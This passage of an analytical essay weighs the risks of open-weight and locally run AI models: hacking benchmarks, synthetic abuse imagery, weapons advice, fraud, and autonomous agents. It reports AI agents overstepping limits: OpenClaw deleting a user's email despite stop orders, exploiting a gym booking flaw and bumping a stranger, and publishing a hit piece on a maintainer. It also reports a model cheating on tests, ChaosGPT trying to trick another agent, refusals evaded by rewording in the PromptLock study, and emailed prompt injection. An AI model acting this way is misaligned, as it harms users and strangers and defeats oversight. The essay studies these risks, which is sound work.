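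Their main evidence comes from ExploitBench, where the model is given each known flaw and its fix. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each, which makes them weaker evidence than attempts at 410 separate flaws would be.

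Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks drawn from other software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The increase from zero matters even though the rates are low, because an attacker may need only one success. In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

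In a less dramatic assessment, reported by Vonk, CAISI calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but places it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best American result. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The two assessments also compare GLM-5.3 with different models, so it can be level with a model from April and still be well behind the best models of September.

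*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, gives another estimate, based on an index that combines several hacking tests. Test scores can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model violated instructions in some of its tests and cheated to get correct answers. Even so, Anthropic restricted an ability in April because it seemed dangerous, and by September anyone who could pay for a suitable server had something close to it.

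### How far desktop models trail

None of those results came from a model that fits on a gaming card. In the best-known estimate for desktop models, published in August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of about 6 to 12 months earlier. That figure is already the full lag behind the leading models, so the 4 to 7 months for large open-weight models shouldn't be added to it.

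If the same lag held in October 2026, a gaming card could run a model comparable to the leading models of between October 2025 and April 2026. That estimate seems too generous for hacking. Epoch warned that developers may tune small models for the public tests it used, and that the lag in real use could be longer. Results on PortBench also suggest a longer lag, since even GLM-5.2 fell well short there, despite having about 28 times as many parameters as the 27-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.2 also failed all 100 of Anthropic's additional tasks, so a desktop model from the same period would probably have failed them too.

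But models of the same size can differ in ability. GLM-5.3 needs about as much memory as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but it is far better at building attacks because Z.ai gave it more training. More training can also improve a 27-billion-parameter model without making it larger. Someone who bought a gaming computer in 2024 can therefore make its AI system more capable by downloading a newer model, without buying any hardware.

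Flash may be the clearest sign of what is coming. It built a working attack in eight hours from public information about known flaws in Chrome. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. At 4 bits per parameter, Flash would still need about seven 24 GB graphics cards, but it has less than half the parameters of the full model.

### What a desktop model can do in late 2026

A good desktop model can write fluent and convincing messages in many languages, summarise a pile of documents, write and correct short programs, and use tools for tasks that take a few steps. Researchers have built an experimental worm around a model that runs on a single graphics card. A desktop model probably can't find new flaws in a modern browser and turn them into a working attack, or get through a company network as reliably as the best closed models. It is also a poor substitute for an expert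 in a specialised field such as virology, because a smaller model holds less knowledge and makes more mistakes.

The first premise therefore holds for the most demanding attacks but not for many ordinary crimes. For example, a fraudster who needs a model to write a polite email posing as a bank gains little if the model can also break into Chrome.

A good harness can narrow the gap without changing the model's weights. Long tasks are hard for small models partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 32 steps is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the harness checks every step and lets the model retry once after a failure, and the second try is as likely to work as the first, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 92% of the time.

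In practice, a model that fails a step once is likely to fail it again in the same way. There is some evidence, though, that the software around a model matters. According to Anthropic, only one model other than Mythos Preview had built complete attacks on ExploitBench before GLM-5.3. It succeeded on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with its developer's private harness. Small changes can help too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai telling it how to set out its answers.

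Retrying helps most when software can check whether an attempt worked. A program either runs or crashes, so an agent can keep correcting the code overnight for the price of the electricity. A harness can't check in the same way whether a stranger will believe an email or whether a laboratory instruction is correct. It can let the model search the web to fill gaps in its knowledge, but it can't make up for a step that the model never gets right.

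## Harm that needs no network connection

The second premise of the case for containment is that harm must leave the machine through a network. The simplest test is an air-gapped laptop, which has no wired or wireless connection to any other device. Its owner uses a memory stick to install a model whose safeguards have been removed. He asks it a question, reads the answer, and can then use what he learned elsewhere.

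The owner of the laptop can read the program's answer and then act on it, repeat it to a friend or put it in a letter. If it is too long to remember, he can print it or copy it to a memory stick. The air gap therefore contains the program but not its effects. For this reason, organisations that keep secrets on unconnected computers also control who enters the room and what they carry out, but nobody does this for a laptop in a spare bedroom.

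A defender of the premise could reply that people can also get dangerous knowledge from an encyclopedia, yet nobody calls encyclopedias uncontained. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The defender now accepts that effects can spread without a network and argues instead that they add little to what people could do anyway. Whether that is right depends on the output, and especially on how much work remains before it can cause harm. A picture can hurt someone as soon as another person sees it, but somebody has to manage to follow instructions before they have any effect.

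### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating how much danger an open-weight model adds. They designed it for judging the release of a model to everyone, but it also works for one laptop. It has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** Specify who would misuse the model, against whom and by what means.
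2. **Establish the existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm people already cause without open-weight models, using web searches, ordinary software or closed models.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include laws, filters, police work and the practical difficulty of the crime.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Compare what people can do with the model to what they could do before, taking the defences into account.
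5. **Consider new defences.** An added risk matters less if society can adapt to it quickly and cheaply.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree because one of them assumes that models will soon improve.

People most often skip the fourth step, and stop once they have shown that a stripped model answers a dangerous question.

In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but a lot to the risk from faked sexual images. GLM-5.3 has probably made the first judgement out of date, but the second has held up well.

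### Synthetic abuse imagery

The clearest harm from offline machines comes from image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Like language models, many are open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

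According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders prefer open models because they run locally, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. The foundation is a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to get it taken down. Its analysts have seen members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company could trace them. Some forums ban people who try to use such services. These offenders choose local models mainly because nobody else can observe the machine, so the isolation that was supposed to protect other people helps put them at risk.

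The victims are real children. Offenders train image models on photographs of particular children, including some whose abuse others photographed years ago. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 models, some reproducing the likenesses of known victims, child actors or young athletes. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on images of the abuse she suffered as a small child, and anyone who finds these models can download them for free.

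IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF placed 65% of the videos in its most extreme category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025.

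These totals are a poor measure of growth. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so a 260-fold increase in the count from 2024 to 2025 does not show that offenders made 260 times as many videos. The true totals may also be much higher, since analysts cannot see files on private disks or in encrypted messages. No one knows what share of the images came from home computers and what share from hosted apps.

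Even so, the evidence of added risk is strong. Abuse imagery existed long before AI, and skilled editors could already fake photographs, but offenders no longer need that skill. Existing defences also work less well against new pictures. Online services catch known abuse images largely by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, and a newly generated picture isn't on the list until an analyst adds it. New defences are hard to find because nobody can recall the weights or monitor a private machine. Some governments are making the tools themselves illegal, so police can at least look for those.

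The IWF rejects the argument that synthetic images might reduce harm by replacing real ones, and says there is no evidence for it. If the argument were right, the added risk could be small or even negative. The IWF cites a 2021 survey by a Finnish child protection group of 5,171 people who had viewed abuse material on the dark web. 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact afterwards. The survey cannot show that viewing caused the contact, since people who already wanted contact may also view more material. It also provides little evidence about synthetic images in particular. In any case, replacement would not help Olivia, because the new pictures are of her.

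A harder case is a picture that its maker never shows to anyone. The child it depicts may never learn that it exists, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it leaves the child worse off or otherwise wrongs them. The pictures in the IWF's totals don't raise this problem, because somebody shared them. Making them required no connection once the model was on the disk, and sharing them took one person with a memory stick or a phone.

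### Advice on weapons and attacks

In a July 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested how models respond to people planning attacks. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Each model received one question at a time, with no follow-up and no tricks for getting around refusals. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research but its technical content stayed the same. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

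A larger round of tests in the autumn covered more than 130 models. According to CBS News, a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. Three in five models failed, including every model whose safeguards had been removed. Unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 with its safeguards removed.

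Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per weight it needs about 4 GB of memory and would run on an ordinary laptop. The researchers ran another stripped model, based on one of Alibaba's, on a laptop, and it answered requests about a biological toxin and about explosives. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that a stripped Google model also answered questions about chemical weapons in tests by the *Financial Times* and the security company Alice.

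The laptop in the thought experiment would therefore answer its owner's questions, but the answers might be useless. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism accepts that its scores measure only how readily a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. Fluent instructions with a serious mistake would count against a model as much as correct ones.

The pilot partly separated the two. The researchers ran web searches equivalent to each request, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave answers that the researchers judged accurate and detailed enough to act on. The fourth step requires this kind of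 comparison, and the results are evidence against the view that a stripped model only repeats the first page of a web search. But the counts include any model that gave even one such answer, so they don't show how often a typical user would get one.

The baseline includes mainstream chatbots as well as web search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They described using major commercial AI systems since 2023 to help with weapons, tactics and security. According to the article, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office also got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If hosted systems already give this kind of help, a stripped model adds less than its 100% compliance rate suggests.

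A locally run system does add privacy, since no provider is watching for suspicious requests. This matters most for a person who is planning alone, because the requests might have been the only sign of the plan that anyone else could see.

There is little evidence so far that terrorists have taken advantage of this. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of terrorists or extremist groups using such models, according to CBS News. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, and that they have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that the effect will be "cumulative rather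 than revolutionary".

Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but draws a different conclusion. A stripped model on a private computer is cheap, simple, easy to adapt and hard to detect, so it fits the description of a technology that terrorists would adopt. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because if many plotters used stripped models and each gained only a little, the combined effect would still be serious.

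Hugging Face, which hosts many of the stripped models, objects to treating them all as harmful. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that refusals also block legitimate work. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models refused to help the company investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. His point about the benefits of models that refuse less is fair, but it does not lower the estimate of the risk.

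### Predictions about a first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) try to work out how such an attack might happen. The paper ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they count an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

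Casper expects the first such incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He argues that refusals, filters and user monitoring work well together, and that only the developer of a closed model can rely on all three. The prediction is fairly safe, since it would be wrong only if the attacker used a well-protected closed model. It also covers both a model with its safeguards removed on a laptop and a badly guarded chatbot on a company's website, without distinguishing between them.

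Casper thinks the risk could become credible within months or a year or two, if it hasn't already. He is most confident about hacking, where he expects an open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. An air-gapped laptop cannot attack a distant company by itself, so this part of the forecast mostly concerns connected machines. Chemical and biological attacks are more relevant to the laptop, but he is less certain about them because there is less public research and no major incident to learn from. He mentions an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about making toxic substances. He thinks this suggests that the models have some capability but doesn't show how much.

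### From an answer to an attack

Unlike abuse imagery, advice on weapons causes harm only if someone does further work. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding correct instructions, a 20% chance of obtaining materials, a 10% chance of doing the practical work successfully and a 50% chance of avoiding arrest. The chance of succeeding at all four is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.3%. If a model without safeguards raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 0.9%.

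With these invented numbers, the model triples the risk, but the attacker still nearly always fails. That increase could still be unacceptable if success would kill thousands of people. Help with the practical work could matter more than help with instructions, because raising the 10% for practical work to 90% would multiply the total risk by nine.

Hong and colleagues measured this kind of practical help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI or with the internet only. The tasks took place in a real laboratory and used skills that serve both ordinary research and the making of dangerous organisms. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong's team registered their method of analysis before learning which results came from which group,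 so they couldn't choose the method that gave the most striking answer.

AI made no detectable difference to how many participants completed the whole series of core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. The 153 participants were split almost equally between the groups, so these rates represent about four people and five people.

With so few successes, however, the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from five people to ten, the difference could still easily have been due to chance. The researchers later pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced their chance of success or more than doubled it.

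The uncertainty grows when several tasks have to go right in a row. If a 1.4-fold advantage applied independently to each of three tasks, a novice with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives about 0.4 times and 18 times as likely. About 95% of the novices with AI failed to finish, which is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all.

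Other research does not settle the matter. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies that seem to contradict each other. Brent and McKelvey, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, concluded that current models could guide users through technical processes needed for biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found in 2024 that AI did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack. The two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so both could be correct. A model might explain a procedure well to someone who still does not write a better plan or succeed in the laboratory.

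The trial's main limitation is the age of its models, because the leading models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. This matters less for a home machine. If desktop models trail the leading ones by 6 to 12 months or somewhat more, a good desktop model in late 2026 may be roughly comparable to those in the trial, though it may be worse at biology because small models hold less specialised knowledge. The trial may therefore be a better guide to the laptop in the thought experiment than to the newest data-centre systems, but it will become less reliable for both as people download better models.

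Existing defences also work better here than against abuse imagery. An attacker still has to obtain materials, and sellers and police can watch for suspicious purchases. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers order. These defences don't depend on seeing what somebody typed into a laptop, so an air gap doesn't weaken them.

### Fraud and harassment

Harassment with faked images takes almost no work once the picture exists. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after someone used "nudifying" apps to make fake naked pictures of them. Eleven boys had helped make or share the pictures. In Romania, a high-school student did the same to 11 classmates. In a much larger crisis in South Korea in 2024, people used Telegram to share thousands of faked sexual images from more than 200 schools, universities and military settings. More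 than 80% of those the police arrested were teenagers.

British children are reporting similar abuse, which IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes as an increasingly prominent threat. When Free Press Journal published its article, Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, had received 420 reports of suspected fakes in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The children themselves judged the images to be fake, and some may be real or made with ordinary editing software.

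It is unclear whether a local model produced the pictures in any of these cases. Many such apps run on a company's servers, and a teenager is more likely to use an app than to set up an image model. The cases are therefore evidence of how much harm the pictures cause, but only indirect evidence about home machines. Still, an open-weight image model can produce the same pictures offline, and a bully can show them to a classroom on his phone without using the internet at any stage. The added risk is large for the same reasons as with abuse imagery. The main difference is that the victim often knows who did it, so a school or the police may be able to act.

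Fraud requires a little more work, because the victim has to believe the message and hand something over. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The criminals' tools are not publicly known. The call needed a connection, but people can make convincing recordings in advance on a machine that has none. They can also post a printed letter from a fake solicitor, or read a script over the telephone, without connecting the machine that produced the text.

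Bengio and colleagues note that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. This makes it difficult to estimate how much harm removing a model's safeguards adds. Fraud was widespread before AI, and a fraudster who leaves out the criminal purpose can get much the same letter from an unaltered chatbot, so removing the safeguards often adds little. It may add more for openly threatening material, such as blackmail, which is harder to disguise.

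Defences against fraud are also fairly well developed. A bank can delay an unusual payment, and an employee can call a colleague back on a known number. Neither needs to know whether a person or a model wrote the message. The air gap limits the fraudster too, since he has to carry every message from the laptop to a phone or letterbox. This is little trouble for someone deceiving one elderly neighbour, but a real obstacle to deceiving ten thousand strangers.

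### What an air gap does prevent

An air gap is much better at stopping harm that nobody intended. An agent on an unconnected laptop can delete its owner's files, but it cannot send an embarrassing email to his employer, spend money or damage a company's server. If its aims turned out to be harmful, it would still need a person to carry out its suggestions.

The lack of a network connection also slows down work that depends on feedback from elsewhere. A model on the laptop can write a program for breaking into a distant network, but somebody has to take the program to a connected computer, run it, and bring the error messages back. A connected agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times overnight. The delay is less of a problem for finding flaws in common software, because the owner can install a copy on the same laptop and let the model test it there.

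Even an honest owner can spread harm by accident. Suppose he uses the offline model to write a small program for his employer, and the model tends to leave security holes in its code, like the models in the experiments on emergent misalignment. He copies the program to a memory stick and installs it at work. The flaw is then on the company's network, although the model itself has never been connected to any network.

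## Tool access and autonomy

How much a locally run model can do without a person depends on what its owner has connected it to and how often it stops to ask for approval. A model on an air-gapped laptop, or in a chat program that only displays text, needs a person to carry out whatever it writes. The case for containment assumes that this is true of every home system, but a harness can turn a model's text into sent emails, payments and deleted files.

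### Access and autonomy as separate settings

Access means the files, accounts, money and devices that a program can reach. Autonomy means how many steps it takes without a person's approval. The owner of a home system controls both, mostly through the harness, and can set each independently.

| | A person approves every step | The program takes many steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Little access** | A chat program that corrects letters the owner pastes in | A coding agent that writes and tests a game overnight in a closed-off folder |
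| **Broad access** | An assistant with the owner's email and bank account that prepares each message or payment and waits for a click | An assistant with the same accounts that sends messages and makes payments by itself |

A coding agent that can only change one folder might take thousands of steps in a night, but the worst it can normally do is ruin that folder. An assistant that needs the user's approval before it acts could still send a month's rent to the wrong person after one careless click.

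Autonomy matters because each unsupervised step is another chance for something to go wrong. If every action has the same probability *p* of harming someone, and the mistakes are independent, then over *n* actions:

chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent performs 200 actions a day and 0.5% of them are harmful on average, it has about a 63% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. An owner who checks every action and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones reduces this to about 10%. These figures don't account for the agent's access, which determines how bad a harmful action can be.

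Some kinds of access are more dangerous in combination. *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, mentions a warning by a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer about agents that can see private data, read material from unknown sources and communicate with the outside world. A stranger could email such an agent instructions, and the agent might follow them and send back the owner's private data.

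### From answering to acting

A program that only replies with text can harm its owner directly, for example with bad medical advice. It can harm other people only if a person acts on what it wrote.

A program that proposes actions and waits for approval can harm any of these people if the owner approves a bad proposal. The owner has a chance to catch the mistake, but only if the program does wait. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own computers, did not wait for approval from Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. According to Root.cz, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting and archiving messages without her approval. Her repeated orders to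 stop had no effect, so she ended the program at her Mac.

Yue wanted the program only to propose actions, but she had given it everything it needed to act without her approval. Her instruction to wait existed only as text in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, and this summary left the instruction out. A harness that blocked every deletion until she clicked a button would have kept blocking them even after the instruction was lost.

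A program that acts without asking can harm its owner's contacts before the owner finds out. Root.cz also reports that after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected OpenClaw to his iMessage account, it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the research group Bau Lab, describes a milder case in which one member's new assistant emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

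An agent can also affect strangers. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, relays a report by Australia's ABC about a man named Andrew, who works for an AI company. He asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list without being asked. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, is more cautious, as the title suggests. If the story is accurate, the other person lost only a place in a queue, but they had no connection to Andrew or his computer.

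The owner can go further and leave a program running for days with access to their passwords. The program can act in the owner's name and harm the owner, their contacts and strangers. A friend who would ignore a stranger's request for money might well trust one from the owner's real address. A mistake on the first day can also affect hundreds of later actions before anyone checks the program's work. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

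Few people could set up such a program until recently. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) explains that earlier agent software required users to write code, whereas anyone who can type a WhatsApp message can use OpenClaw.

### ChaosGPT

An anonymous hobbyist made ChaosGPT in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, an early agent program that broke a goal into smaller tasks and worked through them. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the hobbyist told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, achieve world domination, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. It ran in "continuous mode", which let it act without approval. The Quint quotes the on-screen warning that this mode might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

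ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then started a second agent to do more research. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that this agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching. When VICE published its article, ChaosGPT had affected the world only through two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

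The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributes the failure to ChaosGPT lacking "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. ChaosGPT had no way to get a nuclear bomb, but it could browse the web, save files and run code, and a skilled criminal could do a good deal of damage with those tools. For ordinary crimes, the main limit was probably the model's ability, since agents of that period planned badly and repeated their mistakes.

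The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. Open-weight models have since begun to complete simulated attacks on company networks. A current model with the same goals and tools would still be far from acquiring a nuclear weapon, but it could probably harass or defraud people with some success.

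ChaosGPT also ran on a hosted model with its safeguards in place. Its harness sent every request to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. The model's trained refusals did not stop it from playing the role it was given, although OpenAI could have closed the account.

### The matplotlib agent

The matplotlib case, from February 2026, is much better documented than the gym booking. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that he closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands any new code, and that closing it was routine.

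The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, which researched Shambaugh, wrote an attack of about 1,100 words and published it on its own blog. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says it then responded to the rejection with a link to the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his version of events. His informal estimate suggests that the post did some damage to his reputation.

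The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published and the AI Incident Database (2026) reprinted, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality, which worked much like a system prompt, called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. The file also had a rule against being unpleasant to people.

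Nobody has been able to verify this account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an AI wrote it. Activity records he analysed on his website, The Shamblog, show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that the software ran unattended, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to retaliate.

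The operator switched between models from several providers and named none of them, so it is unclear which model wrote the attack. The use of several providers suggests that the models ran on companies' servers, although OpenClaw can also use a model on the owner's machine, and NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how. Shambaugh saw no sign that anyone had used the usual tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and the operator did not mention using a model with its safeguards removed. But other safeguards were missing, because the operator had given up approving the agent's actions and switched providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

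As a precaution, the operator ran OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the operator's own files, and gave the agent separate accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent still had a blog and an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An owner can therefore limit an agent's access to protect their own household without making strangers any safer. The operator could also shut the agent down, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

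### Unmodified models with broad access

None of the accounts of these OpenClaw incidents mentions a model with its safeguards removed. Trained refusals would have made little difference in most of them, since a model would not be expected to refuse to tidy an inbox or send a text message. A model might reasonably refuse to exploit a flaw in a gym's booking software, but Claude apparently did not refuse, and there is no indication that Andrew had tampered with it.

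A stripped model with no tools would readily write a phishing email if asked, but it couldn't send one. If its owner only chats with it and doesn't want to hurt anyone, strangers have less to fear from it than from the unmodified model that booked Andrew's class. Someone worried about a well-meaning neighbour's AI system would therefore learn more by asking what it can access and how long it runs unattended than by asking whether it still refuses requests.

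The incidents don't show how often agents harm other people. Harm looks more common than it is because strange incidents make the news and thousands of uneventful bookings don't. Some harm may also go uncounted, because a fraud victim may never learn that a model with its safeguards removed wrote the message. The known harms from these agents are small compared with the abuse imagery that people make with image models on their own computers. People make that imagery deliberately, and the model needs no tool access or autonomy to produce it.

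Some owners will give a stripped model broad access and autonomy, as Kjellberg describes doing with Ajax. Removing the refusals probably adds little danger while the owner's requests are harmless. The exceptions are cases like the gym booking, where a harmless request leads to a step that a more cautious model might refuse.

### When the owner's instruction is harmful

Refusals matter more when the owner wants to hurt someone. Permission prompts don't help in that case, because the owner will approve the harmful action. Refusals are one of the few safeguards on a home machine that don't depend on the owner's good intentions, though the owner can remove them.

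*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from New York University, better known as PromptLock, that gives some idea of how much refusals help. Ordinary ransomware contains finished code for attacking a victim's files, but the prototype contained plain-language instructions, which it sent to an open-weight model on another computer. The model wrote new code for each stage, picked out the valuable files, chose what to do with them and composed a ransom note. Once started, the program needed no further human direction.

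The researchers tested it in an isolated setting, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared 30 collections of files, each with ten sensitive files hidden among hundreds of harmless ones. The models were the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The smaller model takes up about 14 GB, so it would fit on a good gaming graphics card. On average, it found 63% of the sensitive files and the larger model found 69%. The code for locking files ran successfully in 85% of the relevant attempts, and the code for destroying them in 95%. The smaller model's code was less reliable, with small errors in seven of the eight cases where it locked the files. Most of these errors would have been easy to correct for, but in rare cases such errors could make files unrecoverable even for a victim who paid.

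Raz and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already put the program on the victim's computer and that it could contact the model from there, so the prototype did not have to break into anything. They also left out any means of spreading to other machines. The experiment therefore shows that a local model can run an attack once a criminal has provided the access, which is often the harder part. It also shows that the relevant access may be to the victim's machine, in which case it doesn't matter how few accounts the model's owner has connected at home.

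The models still had their safeguards, and the researchers used no special tricks to get around them. They worded each request as if it were legitimate, and the model received only one task at a time. The larger model still often refused when the program asked it for code to read out the contents of private files. That stage succeeded in 10% to 40% of its runs, depending on the type of computer, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model, which refused less. But the refusals did not stop the attack. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the larger model refused at this stage but later locked nine of the ten sensitive files, and the only effect of the refusal was a less personal ransom note.

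Removing the larger model's refusals would presumably have made this attack somewhat worse, but the attack was possible without removing them. Refusals should be more effective against a criminal who doesn't disguise the request, as they were in Sokhansanj's tests. Shambaugh says the website versions of ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write an attack like the one on him. He may be right about a direct request, but someone could instead ask for a passionate reply to an unfair rejection and get much the same post.

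Removing a model's safeguards also saves a malicious owner labour. A full run of the prototype used about 23,000 tokens, which would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 and little more than the electricity on a home computer. Raz and colleagues argue that such low costs would let criminals profit from victims too small to be worth a human team's time. This works only if the attacks run unattended. If the model refuses partway through, a person may have to reword the request or do that step by hand, and refusals are less likely once the safeguards are removed.

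## Whether a local machine is isolated from the internet

An agent can send an email or book a gym class only if its computer can reach the internet, and nearly all home computers can. "Local" means that the model's calculations happen on that computer. It doesn't limit what the computer can contact or who can contact it.

### Four states of connection

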